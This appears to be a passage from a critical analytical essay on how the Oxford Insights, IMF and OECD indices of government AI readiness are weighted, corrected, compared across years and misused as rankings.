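India scores 57 points higher than Switzerland on Policy Capacity, but the pillar has a weight of 10%, so this lead adds only 5.7 points to India's total. Switzerland still has the higher total, mostly because it leads by 25 points on Governance and by smaller margins in the two heaviest pillars. If all six pillars counted equally, India's lead on Policy Capacity would be worth 9.5 points, and India would finish 4 points ahead.

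Here are ten countries under both sets of weights:

| Country | Published rank | Rank with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| China | 8 | 12 |
| Denmark | 11 | 5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 25 |
| Estonia | 21 | 14 |
| Poland | 24 | 16 |
| Switzerland | 26 | 38 |
| India | 27 | 26 |
| Malaysia | 38 | 46 |
| Serbia | 40 | 36 |
| Egypt | 52 | 44 |

The United States, France and the United Kingdom take the first three places either way. Lower down, where scores are closer together, the choice of weights often moves a country by six places or more. Switzerland falls 12 places even though its average is only 4 points lower than India's, because 11 other countries score between them.

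The published weights reflect a view of what makes a government ready, and half the total now comes from the two pillars that depend most on the size and wealth of the economy. Estonia has the highest score in the world for Public Sector Adoption, and scores 96 for Policy Capacity and 90 for Governance. It ranks 21st because it scores 54 on AI Infrastructure and 46 on Development and Diffusion. A reader who cares mainly about what the government itself does would probably put Estonia much higher. Equal weights would not be more correct, however, because they would give a country's policy documents as much influence as its computing power, which seems too much.

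### What documents earn

One of the oddest features of the 2023 index was that a single yes-or-no question about a national AI strategy was worth 8.33 points out of 100. In 2025, the entire Policy Capacity pillar is worth 10 points and also covers funding and international cooperation, so the strategy almost certainly counts for less.

The researchers also seem to look more closely at what a strategy contains. In their chapter on Sub-Saharan Africa, Iida and colleagues note that 13 countries promise in their strategies to monitor AI risks, but only four set out a detailed method for assessing them.

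The scores in Policy Capacity still look like marks for documents and commitments. All but three of the 195 are whole or half numbers, which is what a few questions marked in fixed steps would produce. They also have little to do with how advanced a country is in other respects:

| Country | Policy Capacity | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 100 | 3 |
| Australia | 100 | 9 |
| Serbia | 100 | 40 |
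| Egypt | 100 | 52 |
| Germany | 84.5 | 6 |
| Iran | 84.5 | 76 |
| France | 77.5 | 2 |
| Türkiye | 77 | 53 |
| Switzerland | 39 | 26 |
| Slovakia | 19 | 73 |

Türkiye scores 77, only half a point less than France, although Iida and colleagues write that commitments in its national strategy from several years ago "remain unfulfilled". They also say that many countries with strategies lack dedicated AI funding. A high Policy Capacity score therefore shows that a government has made plans, but is weaker evidence that it can carry them out.

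Policy Capacity counts for only 10% of the overall score, but for a country in the middle of the table, plans can matter as much as computing power and data. Scores on this pillar run from 0, which 18 countries received, to 100, while scores on most other pillars are closer together. Among the countries ranked 20th to 60th, Policy Capacity runs from 39 to 100, enough to separate two of them by 6.1 points overall. AI Infrastructure has two and a half times the weight but runs only from about 46 to 69 in this group, so it can separate two countries by up to 5.9 points.

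Switzerland's low score of 39 lowers its rank considerably. If it had scored 100 and everything else stayed the same, its total would be 73.05 and it would rank 14th. If Egypt had scored 39, it would drop from 52nd to 66th. Switzerland scores 89.20 on Governance, ahead of the United States, so its government has clearly not neglected AI. This contrast fits poorly with Iida and colleagues' aim of leaving room for different routes to readiness, and they do not comment on it.

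Formal commitments also count in other pillars. Iida and colleagues attribute the Pacific region's fairly good Resilience result to Australia and New Zealand setting up AI safety institutes and joining the international network of these institutes. Kenya, the network's only member in Sub-Saharan Africa, ranks 18th in the world on Resilience and 68th overall. It scores higher on managing the effects of AI than the Netherlands, Canada or Finland. Membership can show serious interest in AI safety, but it is weak evidence of how well a society would cope with job losses or a cyberattack.

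The Governance pillar is similarly doubtful as a measure of how governments treat people. It is supposed to capture principles that protect people's rights, yet Saudi Arabia ranks 6th on it and China 10th, both ahead of Finland and Canada. These ranks make more sense as a measure of published principles and rules.

### The December error

One footnote in the January version explains the reissue: the December edition "included incorrect scores and rankings", and the new one contains "updated, validated data". The footnote does not give the cause of the errors.

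News reports and official announcements preserve some of the December results:

| Country | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 3 |
| South Korea | 8 | 5 |
| China | 6 | 8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23 | 19 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 31 |
| Ukraine | 40 | 41 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 46 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 |
| Egypt | 51 | 52 |
| Kazakhstan | 60 | 58 |
| Lebanon | 113 | 117 |

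The Philippines' scores show most clearly what went wrong. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported a December total of 57.76, and *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (Context.ph, 2026) listed the six pillar scores behind it. Applying the weights recovered from the January data to those six scores gives exactly 57.76, so Oxford Insights changed the data but not the weights.

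In January the country's scores for Policy Capacity and Public Sector Adoption did not change. AI Infrastructure, Development and Diffusion, and Resilience each rose by about 1.5 points. Governance rose by 12.5 points, from 70.84 to 83.34. This is exactly an eighth of the scale, which looks like a changed score on a single question. The country's total score rose to 60.51, and Governance accounts for about two thirds of that increase.

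The corrections raised some scores and lowered others. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* gives December Resilience scores of 62.81 for Egypt and 69.68 for Kenya. In January, Egypt's score was 61.14 and Kenya's was 70.74. Errors in individual entries across several pillars would fit this pattern better than one faulty formula, but only Oxford Insights could confirm this.

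Some countries also gained points but lost places. Egypt's total rose from 57.5 to 59.1 while its rank fell from 51st to 52nd, and China gained 0.7 points but fell from 6th to 8th. The United Arab Emirates gained 3 points and four places. The Lebanese bank Credit Libanais listed it 23rd on the December figures. Small score differences can easily change ranks in that part of the table, where less than three quarters of a point separates 19th place from 24th in the January version.

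Most of these moves are small, but so are many of the changes that governments celebrate. The Philippines announced a rise of seven places, and the correction added another six between December and January. Since the correction alone moved the country almost as far, the announced rise is not proof of good policy.

Oxford Insights did not correct everything. The January text still describes the Philippines as rising seven places, though the table implies 13. It puts Australia 9th with 73.11 points, fewer than the 74.66 it reports for Canada in 12th place, and it ranks New Zealand 38th where the table has 37th. In 2023, Hankins and colleagues also reissued their edition two weeks after publication, with what they described as minor corrections. Ranks from this index are safer to cite from the table, a month after publication.

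### China, 8th and "understated"

China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th in the corrected 2025 edition, one of the largest moves near the top. Iida and colleagues write that China's position "likely understates its true capabilities" and that the gap with the United States is almost certainly narrower than the ranking suggests.

The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index gives three reasons why outsiders find China hard to measure: its government reveals little about its AI initiatives, data on deployment are hard to get, and its technology industry operates largely apart from Western platforms and standards. As evidence of China's strength, the report notes that Chinese researchers published as much on AI in 2024 as those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined. It also cites the performance of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, and more than $140 billion of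 state investment in chips.

China ranks second in the world on both AI Infrastructure and Development and Diffusion, and it scores more than 90 on both Policy Capacity and Governance, but it scores 49 on Public Sector Adoption, lower than Uganda or Bhutan. One would expect this pattern if researchers could easily find China's official policies but not evidence of what its ministries and cities do with AI. A score of 59 on Public Sector Adoption would lift China to 3rd place overall, and a score of 80 to 2nd. Even a score of 100 would leave it about 4.5 points behind the United States overall.

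The index plausibly underestimates China on the pillar closest to public services. But this is the third explanation Oxford Insights has offered for China's rank, after missing data in 2019 and the difference between readiness and implementation in 2020. It presumably applies to other secretive governments too, yet Iida and colleagues make the allowance only for China, whose strength is obvious from other sources. Readers are unlikely to notice when a less well-known country's score is too low.

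### Why 2025 ranks do not continue the old series

China's 15-place rise reflects changes in both China and the index. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's capabilities, but some of it surely comes from the new method, which changed the question, the indicators and the weights. Switching from the published weights to equal ones alone moves Switzerland by 12 places with the same data, and the redesign changed much more than that.

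The standard way to separate the two effects is for the publisher to recalculate the previous year's table with the new method, or the current year's with the old one, so that both years can be compared on the same method. Iida and colleagues provide no such table in their report, but they still compare ranks across the redesign. Besides China, they describe Spain as up from 31st to 13th and Jamaica as up from 122nd to 99th, and they link Jamaica's progress to its new AI strategy. Jamaica did publish a strategy, and it may well have helped, but without a recalculation nobody can say how much of the 23-place rise came from the change in method.

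Governments and the press made the same comparison. Egypt announced a rise of 14 places, from 65th to 51st, and its communications minister, Amr Talaat, said the rise reflected the success of the country's efforts, including a new edition of its national strategy. Middle East AI News also traced Egypt's progress from 111th place in 2019, although the index used three different methods over that period.

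The same article mentions that only four of the top ten countries in the Middle East and Africa had a higher total score in 2025 than in 2024, and treats this as a sign of Egypt's sustained progress. More likely, the new index is harder to score well on, because it seems unlikely that most of the region's leading governments became less ready for AI in a single year.

Kazakhstan reportedly rose 16 places, to 60th. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* attributed the rise to stronger policies, better digital infrastructure and wide use of AI in public administration. As evidence of that wide use, it cited a score of 73.59 on Public Sector Adoption, but this pillar did not exist in 2024, so the score cannot show improvement. After the correction, The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* reported 58th place as a sizeable jump from 72nd in the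 2023 edition. The size of the rise therefore also depends on which earlier year a newspaper uses for comparison.

The same break also affected countries that lost places. Singapore was 2nd in 2023 and is now 7th. Taiwan has gone from 19th to 31st and Nauru from 79th to 160th. Nauru's new rank is more believable than its old one, which rested heavily on estimates. However, the report does not explain how Oxford Insights scored the countries that had too little data for a rank in 2024.

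New Zealand's result is easier to interpret because one cause is visible in the published scores. It was the only OECD member without a national AI strategy until it published one in 2025, and it now scores 92 on Policy Capacity. If it had scored 39, as Switzerland did, its total would be 5.3 points lower. This difference shows the strategy's effect only within the 2025 method, and New Zealand's 37th place is still not comparable with its 49th place in 2023.

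The 2025 ranks can be compared with one another, within the limits of the index's weights and data. They could start a new series, but the next edition may break comparability again, since Iida and colleagues say they will refine their approach further in 2026. In late October 2026, Oxford Insights still listed the 2025 index as its latest and was inviting governments to submit evidence for the next one.

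## The IMF's AI Preparedness Index

The IMF seems to have published only one set of AI Preparedness Index scores, for 2023, whereas Oxford Insights has rebuilt its index several times.

Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) introduced the index in *Gen-AI*, a paper about jobs. They estimated that almost 40% of the world's jobs are exposed to AI. The share was about 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. Exposure can mean that AI replaces a worker or makes the worker more productive. They expected the outcome to depend partly on how well a country had prepared, so they built an index of preparedness covering 125 countries. The paper carries a disclaimer that it represents its authors' views and not necessarily those of the IMF. Five months later, in June 2024, the IMF put scores for 174 economies on a public dashboard. Melina (2024), in *Mapping the World's Readiness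 for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, presented the dashboard as a resource for identifying the policies a country needs.

The index measures how prepared a whole economy is to adopt AI, including its workers, firms and laws. Cazzaniga and colleagues claim two improvements on Oxford Insights' 2022 index. They say their index is fairer to poor countries because it measures readiness to adopt AI rather than leadership in inventing it, and that it includes policies that help workers change jobs. The first claim is only partly true, because research spending, scientific papers and patents still make up about 8% of the score.

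Very little of the index concerns a government's own use of AI. Online public services account for 2.5% of the total, and government effectiveness is part of one other indicator. A country with well-prepared firms and workers can score well even if its ministries are poorly prepared.

### Twenty-nine indicators, mostly not about AI

The IMF sorts its indicators into four pillars, which it calls dimensions. It rescales each indicator to between 0 and 1 by min-max normalisation, averages the indicators in each pillar, and then averages the four pillars. The last column is derived from this structure.

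| Pillar | Indicators | What they cover | Share of the total per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | Internet users, telephone and broadband subscriptions, cost of access, secure servers, postal reliability, online public services | 2.5% |
| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | Schooling, digital skills, science and engineering graduates, wage setting, retraining, social protection | 2.3% |
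| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | Research spending, frontier technology, credit, tariffs and other trade barriers, movement of capital and people | 4.2% |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | Adaptability of the law to digital business, quality of government | 12.5% |

Only one of the 29 indicators mentions AI. It is a United Nations measure of frontier technology, and the IMF's method note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, describes it as AI-related research activity, counted in publications and patents. Cazzaniga and colleagues explain that they relied on research into how earlier technologies spread because nobody yet knows which institutions an economy needs in order to use AI widely.

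This explains why the index includes some indicators that look out of place, such as fixed telephone lines, which the IMF counts towards accessible, affordable and secure internet access. Counting them made sense when most households went online through a phone line, but they add little alongside the pillar's separate indicators for fixed and wireless broadband. A country also loses points when its people give up their landlines for mobile phones.

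The index uses postal reliability as a proxy for the business environment for e-commerce, presumably because online shops depend on deliveries. It includes tariffs because Cazzaniga and colleagues expect economic integration to promote trade and attract foreign investment and new technologies, including AI. Tariffs, other trade barriers, and the free movement of capital and people together make up half of the innovation pillar and an eighth of the total score. This reasoning makes sense for a country that will import its AI, though it applies better to chips and servers than to chatbots, which reach their users over the internet. Including these measures also lowers the score of a country such as China, which has a strong technology industry but fairly high barriers.

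The labour market indicators reflect a view of economic policy. A country scores higher if firms set wages individually rather than through central bargaining, and if it offers retraining and social protection. Cazzaniga and colleagues want policies that let workers move between jobs while protecting those whom AI harms. Many people would support the protection but not the policies for moving workers between jobs.

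No pillar measures data as such, and the index has no indicator for open government data, the quality of official records or data protection law. By comparison, data made up two ninths of Oxford Insights' score in 2023. This is a large gap for anyone interested in public services, where AI systems often depend on ministry records.

### An eighth of the score from one question

Since the four pillars count equally, an indicator's implicit weight depends on how many others share its pillar:

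digital infrastructure: 1/4 × 1/10 = 1/40, or 2.5%

regulation and ethics: 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, or 12.5%

The adaptability of the legal framework therefore counts as much as internet users, fixed broadband, wireless broadband, the cost of access and secure servers combined. Cazzaniga and colleagues explain why they include regulation, but not why one regulation indicator should count as much as five infrastructure indicators. The unequal weighting seems to come from how few measures of regulation they found.

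Both regulation indicators measure perceptions. One covers how well a country's laws adapt to digital business models. The IMF has described the other in three ways. The January 2024 paper listed it as "overall governance", a correction in March changed this to "government effectiveness", and the method note lists it as "government effectiveness, and voice and accountability". Perhaps only the label changed. But the indicator makes up an eighth of the score, and an efficient authoritarian government would score much higher under the second description than under the third.

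Neither indicator measures rules for AI, or ethics in any ordinary sense, though the pillar's name suggests otherwise. For example, *How the IMF used research to reveal weak AI ethics* (Seow, 2025) treats the index as evidence about AI ethics around the world.

The IMF classifies ten of the 29 indicators as surveys of perceptions. These ten carry about 45% of the total weight because they include both regulation indicators.

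Many of these opinions are also old. Six indicators come from the World Economic Forum, five of them in the human capital pillar and the sixth being the adaptability of the law. The IMF takes the latest available year for each indicator, and five of its six links to the Forum's data are set to 2017 and 2019. The six together carry

5 × 2.27% + 12.5% = 23.9%

of the score. Nearly a quarter of an index "as of 2023" therefore seems to rest on answers from 2019 or earlier, before the pandemic and before ChatGPT. Oxford Insights had the same trouble replacing one of the Forum's 2019 figures, but gave it much less weight.

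The method note has no rule for missing figures. If a missing indicator is dropped from the average, the others in its pillar gain weight. In a pillar with two indicators, the remaining one would account for 25% of the total.

### The check by principal component analysis

Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their simple averages. Equal weights can undervalue the important indicators and overstate the minor ones, and extreme values can distort the result.

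They also believe that preparedness depends on all four pillars together, since good networks are of limited use without skilled workers. The arithmetic mean they chose does not reflect this, because it lets a high score on one pillar fully offset a low score on another. In a footnote they consider a formula that allows only partial offsetting, and object that strong innovation could then partly make up for weak regulation, though the arithmetic mean has the same drawback to a greater degree.

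To test the weights, Cazzaniga and colleagues recalculated the index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives weights from the data. The method treats each country as a point on a graph with one axis for each indicator, and finds the straight line along which the points are most spread out. A country's position on this line is its score on the first principal component. Indicators that rise and fall with most of the others get larger weights. Cazzaniga and colleagues did this within each pillar, rescaled the four results to run from 0 to 1, and added them up. They found the outcome "indistinguishable" from that of simple averaging.

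The agreement between the simple average and the first principal component is fair evidence that, with these indicators, the exact weights inside a pillar matter little to the overall pattern. But it is weak evidence that the index measures preparedness for AI. If every indicator mostly reflects a country's wealth, both methods would rank countries by wealth, because that is what the indicators have in common. They would agree just as well if secure servers were replaced with a measure of wealth unrelated to AI, such as dishwashers per household.

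The scores closely follow wealth. Vota (2026), in *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready*, gives averages of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. Mandon (2025), in the World Bank working paper *Beyond the AI Divide*, looked for the origins of the scores by comparing many combinations of 67 historical, political and economic variables. The most reliable predictor of preparedness for AI in 2023 was life expectancy in 1960. Ten more years of life expectancy were associated with a score about 0.07 higher. Countries that have long been healthy and stable may really be better prepared for AI, so this does not show that the index is wrong. However, an index of general development would pass the same check.

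For the regulation pillar, the check could hardly have failed. If two indicators have a positive correlation r and the analyst first gives them the same spread, as is usual, their correlation matrix is

[1 r; r 1]

and the line of greatest spread runs in the direction (1, 1) for every r above 0. Both indicators get the same weight, whatever the data. The check also kept the four pillars nominally equal. So it had no real way to question the 12.5%.

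Cazzaniga and colleagues make a better argument elsewhere in the paper, where they compare each pillar with the share of workers employed in information and communications, separately for three income groups. The correlations were stronger for regulation and innovation in advanced economies, and for infrastructure and human capital in low-income countries. Differences in wealth between the groups cannot produce these patterns, although differences within a group still might. But employment in information and communications is not the same as AI use, and some of the indicators, such as broadband subscriptions, may be high partly because a country has a large digital sector.

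### Still the scores for 2023

There is no sign of scores for any later year. The World Bank's October 2026 regional report for Latin America still used the index, according to RT en Español's *Los países de Latinoamérica y el Caribe que están mejor preparados* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, but its figures can be checked against Mandon's table, which uses scores he downloaded in November 2024, according to his *Reproducibility package for Beyond The AI Divide* (2025). Thirteen countries appear in both, from Chile at 0.59 to Venezuela at 0.27, and their scores match to within rounding. Without scores for a second year, the index cannot show whether any government has improved.

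The IMF's managing director also still cites the index. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) writes that advanced economies are "three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries". If this is a ratio of average pillar scores, as it presumably is, it doesn't measure how much more infrastructure advanced economies have, because a score of 0 on a min-max scale marks the lowest country in the table, not a country with nothing. For example, if 90 and 40 people in 100 use the internet in two countries, and the highest and lowest figures in the table are 100 and 10, the two countries score 0.89 and 0.33, a ratio of 2.7. If the lowest figure is 30 instead, they score 0.86 and 0.14, a ratio of 6, although internet use in the two countries is the same. The gap in infrastructure between rich and poor countries is certainly large, but the scores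 cannot show that it is threefold.

### "Rather than being used for ranking purposes"

The IMF advises readers to treat the index as an indicative measure for finding areas to improve, and not to use it "for ranking purposes", because so many of the indicators record perceptions. The dashboard still gives every country a score to two decimal places, so readers can easily rank countries anyway.

People immediately used the index to rank countries. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that India ranked 72nd of 174, with China 31st, Sri Lanka 92nd and Bangladesh 113th. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, published the same ranks and attributed them to the index. The World Bank's Latin American report also ordered countries by score.

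India's position shows why the IMF's advice is sensible. Its score is 0.493, and 13 of the 125 economies in Mandon's table score between 0.48 and 0.51. If the old survey data had rated the adaptability of India's laws a tenth of the scale higher, its total would be 0.0125 higher, at about 0.506, and India would rank above the Philippines, South Africa, Brazil and Panama without any change in its networks, schools or research. India's 72nd place means roughly that it is near the middle, well below China and well above Bangladesh. Old data is much less likely to account for those gaps, which are 0.14 and 0.11.

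Preparedness can also be used in analysis without ranking countries. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) modelled AI's effect on growth around the world. They estimated that the effect could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries, and that better preparedness and access would reduce this difference but probably not remove it.

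### The World Bank's 24 overperformers

Ravallion complained that rankings ignore countries' circumstances. Mandon tried to allow for them by comparing each country's score with the score expected from its economy.

His measure of an economy is its complexity, which is high when a country exports many different and sophisticated products. He combined this with a similar measure based on research papers and scaled the result from 0 to 1. He then fitted a straight line,

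expected score = a + b × complexity

in which populous countries counted for more. Across all 125 economies, complexity accounted for 70% of the variance in scores, or 79% without the population weights. He fitted separate lines for 69 middle-income countries and for 43 low-income and lower-middle-income ones.

The published predictions imply that the line for the poorest group is about 0.223 + 0.671 × complexity. Rwanda's complexity is 0.246, so its expected score is 0.388. Its actual score, 0.437, is 0.049 higher.

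To count as an "overperformer", a country had to be above its line and also reach a minimum score, set close to the average for its group. There were 24:

| Group | Minimum score | Overperformers, with the margin above the expected score |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 0.7 | Singapore 0.141, New Zealand 0.099, South Korea 0.092, Australia 0.091, Denmark 0.068, Hong Kong 0.050, Norway 0.034, Finland 0.028, Netherlands 0.019, Japan 0.013 |
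| Upper-middle-income | 0.5 | Kazakhstan 0.160, China 0.102, Malaysia 0.086, Albania 0.061, Costa Rica 0.035, Ukraine 0.025, Indonesia 0.017 |
| Low- and lower-middle-income | 0.4 | Viet Nam 0.068, Morocco 0.061, Sri Lanka 0.053, Rwanda 0.049, Ghana 0.031, Tunisia 0.028, India 0.022 |

The United States has the third-highest score in the index, 0.77, but is not on the list because its economy, the most complex of all, gives it a predicted score of 0.80. The scores in Mandon's appendix are a better guide than its yes-or-no column, which mislabels eight countries. For example, the column marks China, India and Malaysia as ordinary and Brazil as an overperformer.

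Several of the margins are small. Japan's is about as much as its score would change if it moved a tenth of the scale on one regulation indicator. Mandon reports that each group's scores are significantly above the predictions, but he chose these countries because their scores were above the predictions, so the test provides little evidence.

The minimum scores also keep some countries with large margins off the list. The United Arab Emirates beats its expected score by 0.128, about ten times Japan's margin, but is excluded because its score of 0.63 is below the minimum of 0.7. Mongolia has the same margin as the United Arab Emirates but misses its minimum of 0.5 by less than 0.02.

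*AI readiness is a policy choice*, Mandon's World Bank summary for a wider audience, treats a score above the line as a sign of deliberate policy. Policy is one possible cause, but the gap also reflects anything else that affects the score and isn't captured by economic complexity. Of the seven largest gaps in the table, five belong to Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates, Mongolia, Azerbaijan and Oman, which all export mainly oil, gas or minerals. Relying on such exports lowers a country's measured complexity, as Mandon notes for Kazakhstan, but the income can still pay for broadband and universities. The expected scores for these countries may therefore be too low.

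Mandon's other main finding is that regulation and ethics is the top driver of overperformance in every income group. His evidence in the working paper is each pillar's share of the overperformers' total score. Regulation has the largest share in the poorest group, at 30.1%, and in the richest, at 27.9%. Among upper-middle-income countries, digital infrastructure has 28.8% and regulation 24.5%, so the claim does not hold there on his own figures. He weighted the shares by population, so they mostly describe India in the poorest group and China in the upper-middle-income group.

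A pillar's share of the total does not explain overperformance, since regulation could also have a large share in countries that do no better than expected. According to the summary, overperformers also score higher than other countries on this pillar after allowing for complexity, which is better evidence. Countries with capable governments may well score higher than their exports would suggest.

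The summary also advises governments to start with governance, for example by setting up a small AI office, and cites Ghana and Rwanda as evidence. But Ghana's AI strategy dates from 2022 and Rwanda's AI policy from 2023, while half of the regulation pillar seems to come from a survey done in 2019 or earlier, and the other half is about government in general. The new offices can therefore have contributed little or nothing to the scores. Mandon also cites Malaysia's guidelines and AI office, which date from late 2024, after the year the index describes.

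Cazzaniga and colleagues drew nearly the opposite advice from the same index. They call infrastructure and human capital "foundational" and recommend that countries weak in them invest there first, because legal frameworks will do less good without networks and skilled workers. A low-income government can't use its score to choose between the two recommendations, because the index's equal pillar weights count a gain in any pillar as worth the same, which is the point in dispute.

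Most of these objections do not undermine Mandon's suggestion that governments look at comparable countries instead of the leaders. Officials in Kenya, which scores 0.445 against an expected 0.483, would learn more from Ghana or Rwanda than from Singapore. They would do better to check which year each of the 29 indicators' data comes from, and then compare the indicators instead of the total scores.

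## The OECD's AI index and its survey of AI in government

Oxford Insights and the IMF assess governments using public documents and other organisations' data. The OECD also questions governments directly, and in 2026 it published two indices that use their answers. The OECD.AI Index covers a country's AI policy as a whole and uses some data from governments. The Digital Government Index, which has a component on AI inside government, is based on a questionnaire that officials fill in.

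### An index built on a recommendation

The OECD based its AI index on its Recommendation on AI, which its members adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, whereas most index builders start from their own idea of readiness. The Recommendation contains five principles that describe what AI systems should be like, for example transparent and secure, and five that recommend policies to governments. On an early project page, *AI Index*, the OECD announced a measurement framework that would draw on all ten. The index that the OECD (2026) presented in a technical paper on 19 February has one component for each of the five policy recommendations. It therefore measures mostly what countries do to promote and govern AI, and provides little information on whether the AI systems people use are fair or safe.

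An agreed set of recommendations is a better guide to what an index should measure than a vague term like "readiness", but the index's designers still have to decide how much weight to give each recommendation.

The technical paper describes 28 indicators, which the OECD groups into sub-components and then into the five components. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) took the 2024 scores for France and the United States from the technical paper and calculated that year's median for all 38 OECD members.

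| Component | Recommendation behind it | Usual name elsewhere | France | United States | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Invest in AI research and development | Innovation | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.345 |
| Infrastructure | Foster an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI | Infrastructure, data | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Policy environment | Shape an enabling, interoperable governance and policy environment | Governance, regulation | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
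| Jobs and skills | Build human capacity and prepare for changes in the labour market | Human capital | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| International co-operation | Co-operate internationally on trustworthy AI | No common name | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Innovation, infrastructure and human capital each have a component. Data does not, and presumably belongs to the enabling ecosystem.

The OECD (2026) calls all 28 of its indicators AI-specific, whereas only one of the IMF's 29 mentions AI. One of the infrastructure measures comes from the OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. The paper uses public information to count the cloud regions, or clusters of data centres, that the major cloud companies run in each country, and to record which have hardware suited to AI. The count does not rely on government reports, so governments cannot inflate their own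 results. But it leaves out computers that the major cloud companies do not own, such as Gefion, a Danish supercomputer open to public and private researchers. It also treats a country that rents computing power from a neighbour as having none.

Two other data points come from the questionnaire behind the Digital Government Index. One is the government's strategy for cloud infrastructure, which is not really specific to AI. The other is whether the central government uses AI in its internal processes, public services and policymaking. This index therefore also mixes preparation with the adoption it is meant to produce, though carrying out a recommendation can reasonably include both.

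Germany and the United States did not answer the questionnaire in either of the last two rounds. Yet Tran's table has a score for the United States on every component. The OECD must have estimated the missing answers, found them elsewhere, or calculated the scores without them.

### Reading the components separately

The OECD had to make the same choices as other index builders, and its technical paper covers imputation, normalisation, weighting and aggregation. Readers who look at the five components separately can avoid one of these choices, how to weight the components against each other. A plain average of the five would give the United States 0.66 and France 0.54. More than half of that gap comes from research and development, and without that component the averages would be 0.64 and 0.58. A French official learns more from the individual component scores, which put France well above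 the median on policy environment, slightly above it on research, and exactly at the median on jobs and skills.

France scores 0.71 on policy environment and 0.39 on jobs and skills. Tran warns against concluding from this that its policies have run ahead of its workforce, because the two scores measure different things on different scales. A component can have low scores everywhere because of how the OECD normalised its indicators. Comparing each score with the median for the same component avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how large the difference is in people or money.

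The three columns are nearly identical on international co-operation. France leads the United States by 0.01, which is too little to show that French institutions learn more from foreign ones. The tie on jobs and skills is more surprising, since the United States has many of the world's leading AI companies. But the recommendation behind that component is about preparing a whole workforce, so a concentration of top engineers may not earn a high score.

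On its website, the OECD states that the index "is not intended as a country ranking" and does not measure overall AI readiness. The index provides country profiles for identifying relative strengths and weaknesses. The IMF gave similar advice about its own index, but it had little effect. The OECD plans to update its index every year and warns that the indicators may change between editions, so year-to-year changes in a country's results will need the same caution as those in the Government AI Readiness Index.

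Member governments had a say in how the OECD would measure them. An expert group met eight times over two years, and OECD staff presented the method and results five times to the working party on AI governance, where members' delegates sit. The project aimed from the start for a "government-endorsed methodology". A ministry cannot easily dismiss a low score from a method its own delegates discussed, but seeking endorsement also lets governments resist indicators on which they would do badly. The expert group's outside members should limit that risk. They included Stanford University's AI institute and the Joint Research Centre, which co-wrote the OECD's manual on composite indices.

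### What the OECD asks governments

The Digital Government Index is about how the state itself operates. The OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026) presents the latest results. OECD staff collected answers in the first half of 2025 about policies and projects from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2024, so the results exclude anything a government did later.

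The index runs from 0 to 1 and has six dimensions, which cover how coherently a government designs its digital policies, manages its data, shares common tools such as digital identity, opens itself to outsiders, involves users, and anticipates people's needs. Within each dimension, the questions cover a policy's strategy, the resources and rules that support it, how it is implemented, and how its results are monitored. The index measures the foundations of digital government, so it is effectively a readiness index. The OECD makes clear that it does not measure how digital any particular service is or how many people use it.

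The AI component draws on the same questionnaire. According to the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, the scored questions cover

- whether the government has a strategy for using AI, and how openly it drew it up;
- whether it has oversight or ethics bodies;
- how transparent it is about the algorithms it uses;
- how far it uses AI in internal operations, policymaking and public services.

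Officials also answered an annex of open questions on AI. The OECD used these answers for examples and context but did not score them.

The score appears to work like a checklist, which governments can use to see what they are missing. France has every item the component measures, and Estonia, South Korea and the United Kingdom also did consistently well. But once a country has every item, further progress cannot raise its score, and an idle oversight body may count as much as an active one. Belgium, Israel, Latvia, Norway and Portugal improved markedly from 2023, mostly by adopting new strategies, using AI more widely and consulting more openly. A few countries' scores fell.

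### From 0.61 to 0.70

The average score on the whole Digital Government Index, of which AI is only a part, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to 0.70 in 2025. South Korea came first with 0.95, followed by Australia with 0.88 and Portugal with 0.86, according to Global Government Forum's *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government*.

The OECD used the same method in both rounds, so there is no break in series, but the set of countries did change. In 2023 the OECD had data for 33 members, and in 2025 for 36, because Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland joined. Their arrival cannot explain the rise. If all three had scored a perfect 1, the other 33 would still have averaged

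(36 × 0.70 − 3 × 1) / 33 = 0.67

which is well above 0.61. The improvement is therefore real in the sense that governments gave better answers to the same questions.

For AI use, the newcomers matter more:

| Governments using AI in | 2023 (of 33) | 2025 (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 | 31 |
| Public services | 22 | 27 |
| Policymaking | 11 | 13 |
| Oversight and accountability | not asked | 12 |

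Eight more governments reported using AI in internal processes. At most three of them can be newcomers to the survey, so the number among the original 33 countries rose by at least five. The number reporting AI in public services rose by at least two among the original countries. Newcomers could account for the whole increase in policymaking.

Of the 36 governments, 35 used AI in at least one of the four areas, and seven used it in all four: Chile, Estonia, France, South Korea, Latvia, Luxembourg and Norway. The OECD suggests that internal tasks, such as sorting documents, come first because they are structured and fairly safe. Policy advice involves more contestable judgements and needs better data. Governments in 64% of the countries used generative AI, which writes text or makes images, most often to help officials draft and search.

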